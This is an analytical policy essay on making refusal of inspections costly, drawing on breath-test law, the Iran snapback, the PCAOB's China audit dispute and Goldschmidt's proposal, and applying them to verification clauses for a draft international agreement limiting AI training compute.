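Some states make refusing a test futile by having officers get a warrant and take a blood sample, by force if necessary. In at least one part of Louisiana, warrants reportedly eliminated the problem of refusal in the cases where a judge issued them. The US Supreme Court has let states make it a crime to refuse a breath test, but not to refuse a blood test when the police have no warrant.

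### Where states differ from drivers and companies

Authorities can eventually take evidence from drivers and companies by force, but international inspectors can't do the same to a state. Under the Corfu Channel judgment, a government that sends its own forces into another state to collect evidence is also breaking the law. A treaty's q therefore depends on satellites, defectors and inspectors' earlier findings. If those sources are poor, nearly all the deterrence has to come from the penalty for refusing, and the treaty can't rely on the European model of a small fine backed by the police.

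States can also leave an agreement. North Korea responded to a demand for inspection by announcing that it was leaving the NPT. A driver in New Hampshire can't opt out of the state's traffic laws, and a company can avoid the Commission only by giving up a very large market. If a government would lose 60 by leaving an agreement, a penalty of 95 for refusing deters it no more than a penalty of 60, because it can refuse, leave and avoid the rest. Raising R above the value of membership to the state being penalized therefore adds no deterrence. An agreement that gives its members very little can't punish refusal effectively, whatever penalties its text provides.

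Inspecting a government can also expose far more than a breath test, which reveals one number. Saddam Hussein thought that inspectors could help his enemies find and kill him, and some of the governments in Jelnov and colleagues' model would rather be bombed than inspected. For such a government, s may be larger than any penalty other states would be willing to impose, and raising R would only increase its punishment for refusing.

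A government should respond more reliably than a driver to the difference between the penalties for refusing and for being caught, because it has lawyers, days to think and a copy of the agreement. Drivers decide within minutes, late at night, usually after drinking and often without knowing the law. Iraq is a reason not to rely on this too much, since its officials were working under contradictory orders and were afraid to tell Saddam the truth.

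Drivers also have good reason to expect the penalty, because licensing offices routinely suspend the licenses of thousands of drivers who refuse each year. A treaty body may never have punished a refusal, and its members may have trade or alliances to protect. If a violator thinks there is only an even chance that the other members will impose the penalty for refusing, R in the original example has to exceed 190 instead of 95. If the violator thinks there is also only an even chance that they would punish a proven violation, R has to exceed 120, which is still more than the penalty for the violation.

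## Consequences that need no new vote

A violator discounts a penalty it doesn't expect to face, so more certain punishment can deter it, as harsher punishment can. One way to make punishment more certain is to agree on the penalty in advance and let it take effect unless somebody stops it.

### Why findings often lead nowhere

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and said in a joint statement with Iran that the decision had no legal basis. Since both can veto any Council action, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls such action unlikely. When the board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it didn't. The Council's voting rules were the same in 2026, but relations between its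 permanent members were much worse.

Governments can also avoid making a finding. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium without declaring it. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. Russia and the United States both missed the April 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, and the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention settled for closer reporting. Leniency was defensible in both cases, because South Korea's experiments were small and Russia and the United States were destroying their weapons under inspection. But other governments could reasonably conclude that the response depends partly on who the violator is. The International Group on Global Security's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007) calls past responses to breaches inconsistent, and lists allies on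 the Security Council among the factors that complicate a judgement.

A government may sincerely promise to punish a refusal and still have good reasons to hesitate when one occurs. Sanctions reduce its own trade and might provoke a fight, and the damage from the violation may already be done. A violator that foresees this has little reason to take the promise seriously.

### The parts of an automatic consequence

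Suppose an agreement provides for a ban on selling certain equipment to any state that keeps inspectors out for more than ten days. The head of the inspectorate certifies that this has happened, and the ban starts 30 days later. The state can avoid it by admitting the inspectors, and two thirds of the members can vote to cancel it. This arrangement has six parts:

- The *trigger* is the event that starts the process, in this case ten days without access.
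- The *certifier* is whoever decides that the trigger has occurred, in this case the head of the inspectorate.
- The *waiting period* is the time between certification and the penalty, in this case 30 days.
- The *penalty* is the ban on sales.
- The *cure* is what the state can do to avoid or end the penalty, in this case admitting the inspectors.
- The *stop* is how other members can halt the process when the state has not cured the breach, in this case a two-thirds vote.

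The three-quarters vote needed to block a challenge inspection is a stop of the same kind.

An automatic penalty still depends on the certifier's judgement of whether the trigger has occurred. The certifier may be less willing to find that it has if a penalty follows. The IAEA board's 2025 finding against Iran received 19 of 35 votes, and some of those 19 governments might have abstained if their votes had led directly to sanctions. A technical official is less exposed to this pressure than a council of governments, though governments also choose the official.

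Automatic penalties can also be imposed by mistake. This is much less likely if the trigger is lack of access, because inspectors know whether they got in but may be wrong about what is inside. A party that refuses an inspection with nothing to hide is still penalized, but for the refusal, which is itself a breach. Floods and fighting are harder to handle because they can keep inspectors out through no fault of the host. An agreement can allow for them with a short list of accepted excuses, each with an end date, and a waiting period long enough for ordinary obstacles to clear.

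### A countdown for blocked audits

The best example of an automatic consequence for refused inspections comes from financial regulation. A 2002 US law requires accounting firms that audit US-listed companies to submit to inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the country's audit regulator. Chinese authorities refused to let it inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, and the stand-off lasted more than a decade, according to the law firm Orrick (2022).

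In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to ban trading in a company if the PCAOB determined for three years in a row that a foreign authority was preventing complete inspections of the company's auditor. Neither agency had to find anything wrong with the company's accounts. The PCAOB made its first determinations against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. About 200 companies faced removal from American exchanges, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*.

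China gave way in stages during 2022. In March the PCAOB opened three investigations of Chinese and Hong Kong firms, and in April the Chinese securities regulator began helping it obtain documents. On 26 August the two sides signed a protocol. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) gives three tests of complete access: inspectors had to be able to choose firms and audits without consulting China, see and keep complete working papers, and question anyone involved in an audit.

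The PCAOB tested the agreement before changing its finding. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They chose kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including audits of large state-owned companies. The PCAOB reported that China handed over everything on time and without redactions. On 15 December 2022 it withdrew its 2021 determinations, which reset the countdown. Two weeks later Congress shortened the countdown from three years to two.

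The inspectors found many possible deficiencies, but their type and number were about the same as in other first inspections around the world. The years of refusal therefore don't seem to have hidden unusually bad auditing at these two firms. Eight audits by firms in large international networks are weak evidence about smaller Chinese auditors, but the result is a reason to be cautious about treating a refusal as strong evidence of violation.

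### Why China gave way

Erica Williams, who chaired the PCAOB, said in *PCAOB Secures Complete Access to Inspect, Investigate Chinese Firms* (2022) that access was possible only because of the leverage Congress had created through the law. The timing supports this, since China refused for more than a decade and then agreed within nine months of the first determination. *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022) complains that compliance took "more than 15 years and an act of Congress". But American officials had an obvious interest in crediting an American law.

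Another explanation is that China badly needed foreign investors in 2022. Chinese shares in New York crashed that March, and within days the Chinese government promised to support overseas listings. However, the crash began soon after the SEC named the first five companies under the new law. Investors were also worried about lockdowns and sanctions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the law was probably one of several causes of the crash.

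The inspections may also have become less of a threat to China's secrets. The ride-hailing company Didi, which held extensive data on Chinese passengers, left the New York Stock Exchange in June 2022. In August, two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave too. Some of their past audits remained open to inspection, but American inspectors would see fewer sensitive files in future. In terms of the penalty condition, China reduced *s*, the value of the secrets it would expose, as the penalty for refusing came closer.

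The law was probably necessary for a concession in 2022, and the departures probably made the concession easier. The threat was believable partly because the United States controlled access to its own stock markets and no foreign government could veto the ban. The ban would also have hurt American shareholders, so officials would have had a reason to keep postponing it if it had been discretionary. Under the countdown, the ban would take effect if they did nothing.

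The law has at least two weaknesses. The ban would fall on companies, which can't order Beijing to open their auditors' files, though a company could escape it by hiring an auditor that the PCAOB can inspect. The countdown to a ban also resets after one year of allowed inspections, so under the two-year version, a government could in principle block inspections every other year without ever triggering a ban. The PCAOB can issue a new determination without waiting for its yearly review, but that doesn't remove the incentive to alternate.

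American officials still suspect evasion. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that new PCAOB members would examine whether China was gaming the agreement. In October 2026, PCAOB chair Demetrios Logothetis watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior Chinese regulators in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) adds that the American side insisted it had not lowered its standards. Four years after the agreement, the inspections continue and the United States has never had to use the ban.

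### The Iran snapback

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, including the Security Council's. Western governments worried that if Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect at the UN, therefore allowed the old sanctions to return without a new vote to impose them. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. France, for example, could restore them over Russian objections by vetoing any such resolution.

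The accuser's own notification started the snapback process, and no neutral body had to certify the violation. Governments argued over who was entitled to make that notification. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to use the snapback in 2020. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that the United States was no longer a participant, and most governments continued to treat the sanctions as lifted.

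Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They complained mainly that Iran had far exceeded the limits on enriched uranium, so the sanctions were not a penalty for refusing an inspection. But they offered to delay the sanctions by up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

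In response to the threat, Iran agreed with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September on a procedure for resuming inspections, but it gave no immediate access to the bombed sites, and the Europeans were not satisfied. Ten days later, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four of the nine votes it needed in the Council, so no veto was necessary to block it. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions' return for six months also failed, and the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025.

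Iran responded by giving inspectors less access. Its foreign minister declared in early October that the Cairo arrangement was no longer relevant, and Iran formally cancelled it that November. A year later, Murphy reported that the IAEA's only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency's last estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, was 440.9 kilograms, and it still could not verify what had become of that uranium.

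Iran and its critics disagree about whether inspectors could safely return. Iran's ambassador told the IAEA's board in September 2026 that safe access to the sites was "materially impossible" because of the strikes, while the four Western powers said in November that no technical reason prevented it. The Al-Monitor article *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that IAEA head Rafael Grossi called access Iran's legal obligation. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Such an agreement would not make an unsafe visit safe, so at least part of Iran's refusal looks like bargaining.

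This poor record isn't a clean test of automatic penalties. Iran had other reasons to keep inspectors out, because Israel and the United States had bombed it two months before the Europeans acted. American sanctions had also cut off much of its trade since 2018, so the UN sanctions added less than they would have against a country that traded freely.

### Sanctions without enforcement

The snapback legally restored the UN sanctions on Iran but could not make other governments enforce them. The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad and ban arms deals. A committee is meant to oversee them, and a panel of experts is meant to report violations. Kossaify (2026) reports in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that China and Russia rejected the committee's legitimacy and effectively blocked its work. The UN secretary-general proposed members for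 the panel, but the Security Council never approved them.

On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate, as the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reported. Eleven members had voted for it. Russia argued that resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025, leaving the Council no basis even to discuss the matter. France replied that the older sanctions had legally returned three weeks before that date, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). France's timing argument seems stronger, since the snapback's expiry shouldn't undo sanctions it had already restored. But France can't staff the panel just by being right about the timing. An automatic penalty works better if it needs no new staff, budget or committee. The SEC, for example,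 could carry out the trading ban alone.

The snapback's worst omission was a provision for ending the restored sanctions once Iran complied. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto. An Iranian official who wanted to readmit inspectors therefore couldn't promise colleagues that the sanctions would end. Saddam Hussein complained of the same problem in the 1990s. China was in a much better position in 2022 because the regulator could withdraw its finding as soon as its staff had tested the access.

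The snapback left room to bargain, with 30 days and a six-month delay on offer, although critics also argue that automatic penalties leave none. The real constraint was the expiry date in October 2025, after which the Europeans would have lost the power to act. Without an expiry date, they could have waited to see whether the Cairo arrangement opened any sites.

### Pushing a state out

A penalty might drive a state to leave the treaty, as North Korea gave notice of doing in 1993. In September 2026, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to withdraw from the NPT, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that they were still debating withdrawal in November. On 23 November, the head of parliament's national security committee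 said parliament could pass a withdrawal law quickly once the country's leaders decided, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

By then the sanctions had been back for almost 14 months, and Iran was still a member. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because Iran was already keeping inspectors out of the sites that mattered most, so leaving would have gained it little and might have provoked another attack. The lawmakers were also reacting to a war, so it is hard to blame the sanctions for the bill.

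### The danger of escalation

In June 1994 the United States was seeking UN sanctions on North Korea, which had said it would treat them as an act of war. Former US president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, offered to freeze the nuclear programme. Washington stopped pressing for sanctions. That October the two governments signed a deal that kept the plutonium reactor shut for about eight years. An automatic penalty that June, with no way to stop it, might have ended the talks or started a war.

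Both sides in a dispute can also commit themselves to automatic penalties. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law ordering the government to cut back inspections if other states didn't ease sanctions on its banks and oil within two months. They didn't, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the agreement that had given the IAEA wider access. Such a commitment is supposed to make the other side give way, but it can't if the other side has also committed itself, and both then suffer penalties they didn't want to impose.

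Leaving everything to discretion can be dangerous too. Before the Iraq war, governments never agreed on what the Security Council's warning of "serious consequences" allowed. A fixed and limited penalty at least makes clear what a refusal will lead to. To reduce the risk of escalation, an agreement could exclude military force from the automatic penalties and let a large majority pause a penalty for a fixed time. Without an end date, governments that find the penalty inconvenient will extend the pause by doing nothing.

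### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's inspection department, has proposed that the Security Council adopt in advance a binding resolution that applies to any state the IAEA finds in non-compliance. The state would first have to give inspectors much wider access, until the agency could conclude that the state's declarations were correct and complete. If it refused, it would have to suspend enrichment and reprocessing. If it still refused, other states would have to stop military co-operation with it. Goldschmidt also wants the Council to decide in advance that a state which leaves the NPT after such a finding threatens international peace, and that its existing nuclear equipment and material must stay under inspection.

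The best feature of this proposal is that wider inspection is the first consequence. If the board misjudged an innocent state, that state would lose some privacy but could clear itself, whereas an export ban would hurt it without showing whether it had complied. The rule on withdrawal also makes leaving less attractive. North Korea could still have ignored both rules, but it could not have argued that its notice of withdrawal released it from inspection.

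Goldschmidt's version has the Council "automatically" adopt a further resolution naming the state, but members would still have to vote on it, and a permanent member could break its earlier promise by vetoing it. To avoid this, the standing resolution would have to impose the duties directly on any state that the IAEA's board reports. The permanent members might be more willing to agree while no ally is in trouble. However, they already have a good idea of which allies might get into trouble, and the Council has never adopted the proposal.

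The table compares the three mechanisms.

| Part | Audit law | Iran snapback | Goldschmidt's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A foreign authority blocks inspections | Significant non-performance of the 2015 deal | Non-compliance with an inspection agreement |
| Certifier | The PCAOB | Any state in the deal | The IAEA's board |
| Waiting period | Three years of findings, later two | 30 days | A deadline before each further step |
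| Penalty | A trading ban | Return of UN sanctions | Wider inspection, then limits on nuclear work, then no military co-operation |
| Cure | Complete access | A new deal within 30 days, but none afterwards without a vote | Co-operation until the IAEA is satisfied |
| Stop | A new act of Congress | A Council resolution, open to veto | A new Council resolution, open to veto |

### Graduated steps and time to cure

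Goldschmidt's penalties start small and grow. Other governments are more likely to let a small penalty go ahead, so a violator can expect to lose more from it than from a larger one. For example, the expected loss is 60 from a penalty of 200 with a 30% chance of taking effect, but 80 from a penalty of 100 with an 80% chance. A small first penalty also does less damage if the finding is wrong, and leaves the state more reason to stay in the agreement.

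The disadvantage is that a violator may finish before the serious penalties begin. If a forbidden project needs four more months and the first heavy penalty comes after six, the violator faces only the light ones. A three-year countdown would be far too slow for a weapons programme. It was tolerable for audits because accounting firms keep their working papers, so inspectors could still examine old audits.

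A free cure period also rewards waiting. The violator in the original penalty example expects to lose 80 by admitting inspectors at once. If it can use 30 free days to clean up and cut the chance of discovery from 70% to 30%, it expects to lose only 40 by admitting them on the last day. The violator will use all 30 days unless it loses more by waiting than the 40 it saves.

An agreement can penalize a delay without permanently punishing hosts whose delay was honest. For example, it could suspend a benefit from the first day and make up the loss if the inspectors eventually get in and can still do their work properly. Without the second condition, a host could strip the building, let the inspectors in, and recover what it had lost.

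Relief can also come in steps. In November 2026 the IAEA was asking Iran only for "incremental steps" towards inspections, Hürriyet Daily News reported, but the restored UN sanctions did not provide for relief in matching steps. An agreement could lift one restriction after a first visit and another after inspectors have verified the uranium. A government might allow the easy visits to gain relief while keeping the important building closed, so most of the relief should depend on access to that building.

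## Making refusal costly in an AI agreement

A detailed draft treaty on AI gives a government 24 hours to open a suspected site to inspectors, but sets no penalty for keeping them out. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until the world can do so safely.

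The draft limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) must keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility.

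An Executive Council, which begins with only the United States and China as members, must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. During the 24 hours, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This is stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which doesn't let inspectors search departing staff. A country can face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

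The consensus rule lets either founding member block an inspection on its own territory. The chemical weapons treaty excludes both the accuser and the accused from the vote on stopping an inspection, but this draft does not. If China voted against inspecting a Chinese site, that wouldn't count as a refusal, because there would be no valid request. The 24-hour deadline therefore mostly binds countries not on the council.

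The inspected party must also approve the inspectors. The treaty's technical body is supposed to help keep lists of acceptable inspectors, but the draft sets no deadline for objecting to them. A government could accept an inspection in principle and then reject every team.

*Article X*, part of a very similar draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about superintelligence, requires only a majority of the council. This would stop one member of a five-member council from blocking an inspection of itself, but it changes nothing on a council of two, where a majority is both members. The draft sets the same 24-hour deadline and also states no penalty for missing it.

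### How a refusal would move through the draft

Elsewhere, Scher and colleagues do attach consequences to missing information. If the technical body can't be sure what a group of declared chips is doing, the chips must be switched off. A developer that gives inspectors too little access to its training data can lose permission for the training run. Chip production must stop at any factory that the technical body can't monitor. The agreement expressly makes mistreating a whistleblower a violation that the council can punish. Scher and colleagues could easily have added a similar sentence about refusing an inspection.

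Without one, a refusal would go through the article on disputes. The accusing government complains to the accused government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then find a violation and demand more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions". But the finding needs consensus too, so the United States or China could block it. The drafters' notes published by If Anyone Builds It suggest that the council's recommendations could go on to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

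Protective actions range from cyberattacks to military strikes. A party may take them on its own judgement if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of any of six listed articles. The article on inspections isn't one of the six. A government determined to act on a refusal could still argue that the refusal also breaks the article on declaring chips, which is on the list and requires "timely access" to relevant facilities. It could also count the refusal as part of its credible evidence.

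The draft does help an accuser in one way, by presuming that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence. The accuser therefore needn't prove the motive, but must still show that the training took place, which is hard to do without access to the building.

Under the draft, governments should try sanctions, visa bans and the Security Council before taking protective actions, except in emergencies. None of these steps is automatic or has a deadline. The draft therefore has no fixed response when a state refuses to admit inspectors, which is the breach they can prove most easily.

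*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions two possible remedies in a footnote. An agreement could define non-cooperation as a procedural violation, and it could presume that non-cooperation indicates a substantive one. The first has almost no drawbacks, and every agreement should include it. The second needs limits, because innocent governments have several reasons to keep inspectors out of data centres.

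### Why a day matters more with AI

A large enough cluster of connected chips can finish a forbidden training run very quickly. The table uses Scher and colleagues' estimates of how long different clusters need to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP and how easily governments could find those clusters.

| H100-equivalent chips | Time to reach the ban | Progress in 24 hours | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
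| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | More than 8 times the limit | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 86% of the limit | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 9% | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | 1% | Probably hard |

The largest clusters could exceed the limit several times over before the 24-hour deadline for access. They are also the easiest to find, and inspectors should already be monitoring any that their owners have declared. The deadline is therefore most dangerous when monitoring fails at a very large declared site, or when a hidden cluster of around 10,000 chips is already partway through its run.

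A trained model is also easy to move. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That fits on a memory card, and a 10-gigabit connection could send it abroad in under three minutes. The draft lets officials search cars at the gate but has no equivalent rule for data leaving by cable. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model.

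A short delay puts evidence at greater risk at a declared site than at an undeclared one. In an undeclared building, the chips are the evidence. Ten thousand H100s fill a large hall, so nobody can secretly move them past a watched gate in a day. In a declared data centre, the chips are lawful, so inspectors need logs and saved models to tell whether anyone misused them, and the owner can delete those files in minutes.

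Chips have many lawful uses, which makes the inspection itself harder. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An AI inspector may have to judge what a program was for, while a chemical inspector can often test whether a substance is present. The people best able to make that judgment about a program can earn several times an inspector's salary in industry.

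Data centres also hold valuable secrets. Daley notes that a monitor checking one training run might learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which buildings do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Scher and colleagues' draft increases the risk of exposure for smaller countries. Inspectors are supposed to report only what is relevant, but the technical body must pass all its information, including inspection results, to the United States and China, so a third country that admits inspectors is in effect reporting to two foreign intelligence services.

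An unexplained delay at a declared data centre is therefore quite suspicious, though a believable claim of secrecy makes it less so.

### Pauses, markets, chips and licences

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who can't tell whether a state is complying first request clarification, then open a focused investigation, then carry out more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, the inspecting side could demand a *precautionary pause*, in which the state switches off some or all of its AI clusters while the investigation continues.

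A pause at declared data centres needs no new technology if inspectors are there to watch, but it gives no assurance about hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues warn that a pause could be expensive, though the direct cost of a short one looks bearable. At $2 per chip per hour, the rental price they use in another calculation, 10,000 idle chips cost $480,000 a day. This excludes the harm to hospitals, banks and other customers who rely on the chips, and that harm could be much larger.

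They also propose *partial penalties*. When the evidence is ambiguous, the parties would impose part of a penalty, or all of it with some probability. This stops a state from building up a serious violation through several doubtful acts without ever being penalized. A reduced penalty makes sense when there is little evidence besides the refusal, but a random one would be hard to justify to the government that received it.

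Daley wants graduated consequences, such as suspending reciprocal market access, but does not work out the terms. Governments already know how to suspend market access. The threat of a ban worked in the audit dispute, where a ban would have done the United States fairly little harm. If the United States and China cut each other off from large markets, both would suffer, so each would expect the other to hesitate.

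Another option is to withhold chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates export controls as usable now, because governments already operate them. They work slowly, since a state cut off from new deliveries still has its existing chips for several years. They work best against states that import all their chips. China is building its own chip industry, and the analysts Ansari cites disagree about whether it is generations behind or close to parity with recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a model in which very strict controls backfire by pushing the rival to develop its own chips faster. The United States isn't fully self-sufficient either, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the most advanced AI processors.

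The most automatic response to a refusal would be to let the chips' operating licence lapse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes how this would work. A regulator gives each chip a budget of computation. The chip counts its own operations and shuts down or slows drastically when the budget runs out. The owner then needs a new licence, which can arrive on a physical device if the data centre isn't connected to the internet. If the owner has refused an inspection, the regulator doesn't issue one, and the chips shut down or slow without anyone having to vote on it.

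In one design that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. A centre with 100,000 chips would then work like one with 1,000, and would need 12 days for a banned run instead of less than three hours. Large clusters would also need licences that last only hours, because a 30-day licence for 100,000 chips would allow enough computation for more than 250 banned runs before it lapsed.

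According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, could provide a basic version of these licences within about a year. They rate its tamper resistance as low and warn that someone might forge licences. Building the lock into the hardware is safer but takes longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough data centres have the new chips.

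| Response | Readiness | Whom it could bind |
|---|---|---|
| Pause at declared data centres | Ready if inspectors are on site | Any party that obeys the order |
| Partial penalties | Ready, with nothing to build | Parties that the others are willing to punish |
| Suspended market access | Ready | States that depend on the others' markets |
| Withheld chips | Ready | Importers, and China less as its industry improves |
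| Lapsing licences in firmware | About a year | Companies and less capable states |
| Lapsing licences in hardware | Roughly six to eight years until widespread | Users of chips that contain the lock |

A government that makes its own chips could leave the lock out. Other governments may also refuse to buy chips that the United States can switch off, and Ansari considers remote shutdown speculative for that political reason. Scher and colleagues mention a more balanced version, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. That would bind both leading powers, but it would also give each a weapon against the other's economy. Baker and colleagues' safeguard of requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action seems essential here. The accused state can't be one of those parties, because it would block the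 shutdown.

If the United States or China refuses an inspection, the most valuable thing the other can withdraw is probably its own restraint, much as the United States withheld its New START data from Russia. But if a country responds to a refusal by resuming large training runs, the agreement has failed at its main purpose. It is therefore better to reduce the refuser's computing power than to let everyone else increase theirs.

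### Lowering the penalty that is needed

Besides raising the penalty for refusing an inspection, an agreement can reduce what a state gains by refusing. A violator that refuses avoids the expected penalty for being caught, protects its secrets and benefits from the delay, while a compliant state only protects its secrets.

Suppose the suspected building is on a military base. The numbers in this example are invented. The penalty for a proven violation is 100, and inspectors would catch 70% of violators. Full entry would expose secrets worth 150, and finishing a forbidden model during the delay is worth another 150. A pause cuts the gain from delay to 10, because the violator can still tidy up but can't finish the model. A limited check that protects unrelated information cuts the loss of secrets to 10.

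| Rules | Penalty needed for a violator to admit inspectors | Penalty needed for a compliant state |
|---|---|---|
| Full entry, no pause | 370 | 150 |
| Full entry, with a pause | 230 | 150 |
| Limited check, with a pause | 90 | 10 |

A penalty of 120 is enough only under the last set of rules. Under the first two, both the violator and the compliant state would refuse, so refusal would not help distinguish them.

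The third row assumes that the limited check still catches 70% of violators. If protecting secrets left so little to examine that the check caught only 40%, a penalty above 60 would get inspectors in, but most violators would pass.

The best privacy-preserving checks are not ready. Baker and colleagues describe small computer clusters, secured by both sides, that would re-run part of a data centre's logged work and report only whether it complied. They expect that determined states could get around such technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Daley considers it conjecture that any system could fully separate evidence of compliance from other secrets when the opponent is a state. For now, a limited check would have to rely on simpler methods, such as covered screens, randomly chosen rooms and measurements of electricity use.

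### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration with invented deadlines and penalties. It assumes the technical body has inspectors stationed in the country, as Scher and colleagues' draft would require at many declared data centres.

| Time after notice | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The head of the technical body approves the request and names the building and the suspected breach. Observers watch the exits, and the host cuts outside data links that nobody is monitoring. |
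| Hour 2 | The host cuts the building's electricity use to a tenth of normal and preserves all logs, unless it claims an accepted excuse. |
| Hour 8 | A host that kept the power on for an essential service allows a limited check. |
| Hour 12 | This is the deadline for offering an alternative to entry. The technical head accepts it only if it could reveal the suspected breach. |
| Hour 24 | Inspectors enter or begin the alternative. If they can't, the technical head certifies a procedural breach, and the host gets no new chips or approvals for training runs. |
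| Hour 72 | The parties presume that the building holds an undeclared cluster of the suspected size, unless the host disproves it. The host must switch off the same number of declared chips. |
| Day 7 | The other parties suspend market access that they listed in advance. |

The accepted excuses for refusing or delaying an inspection are fire, flood, fighting, and a service that people's safety depends on. The first three suspend the penalties for up to 72 hours at a time, as long as observers or satellites can confirm the danger, but the host must still keep its chips off. Secrecy isn't an excuse, though a host with secrets can offer an alternative, such as a limited check.

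The host can end the penalties at any time by giving access, as long as inspectors can still answer the original question. If the host has wiped the logs or removed the chips, the technical head may keep some restrictions until other evidence resolves the question.

The presumption at hour 72 is deliberately narrow. Its only consequence is that the host loses some declared computing power, which roughly cancels what it would gain from a hidden cluster. This penalty is reversible and also works against a country that makes its own chips. The host can rebut the presumption with electricity bills, delivery records or a late inspection, so an innocent host should be able to clear itself easily.

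In Scher and colleagues' draft, each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States could cancel a certification against itself. The clause would therefore need to remove a member's veto in any case where it is the accuser or the accused. While the council has only two members, this would leave most serious cases without a veto.

### The clause against a violator

Suppose a government is running 10,000 undeclared chips under an army base and is halfway through a banned training run, with 14 hours left, when it receives notice of an inspection. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, it could finish the run, send the model elsewhere and wipe the disks, and still have almost ten hours before it had to admit inspectors. They would find an illegal cluster, but only after the model had been trained and moved.

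Under the clause, the government has to cut the power by 90% after two hours, when the run is about 57% complete. Finishing the run on the remaining power would take another five days. Observers can check the cut from outside by measuring the electricity supply or the building's heat. Ansari rates coarse power monitoring as usable now, although it can't show what the electricity is for.

Suppose a host that refuses inspection for a month faces penalties totaling 120. A violator prefers a limited check to refusing if the penalties exceed 90, so it lets the inspectors in. They have a 70% chance of finding the cluster.

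The violator could also ignore the pause, since nobody outside can turn off the power. It would then gain 150 from finishing the model, and would admit inspectors only if the penalty for refusing was above 230. The clause therefore needs a harsher penalty for hosts that keep the power on without an excuse. If all the penalties started at once and at double strength, they would total 240, which is barely enough. If the violator thinks there is even a one-in-ten chance that the others won't impose them, the expected penalty falls to 216, below the 230 needed, and it finishes the run.

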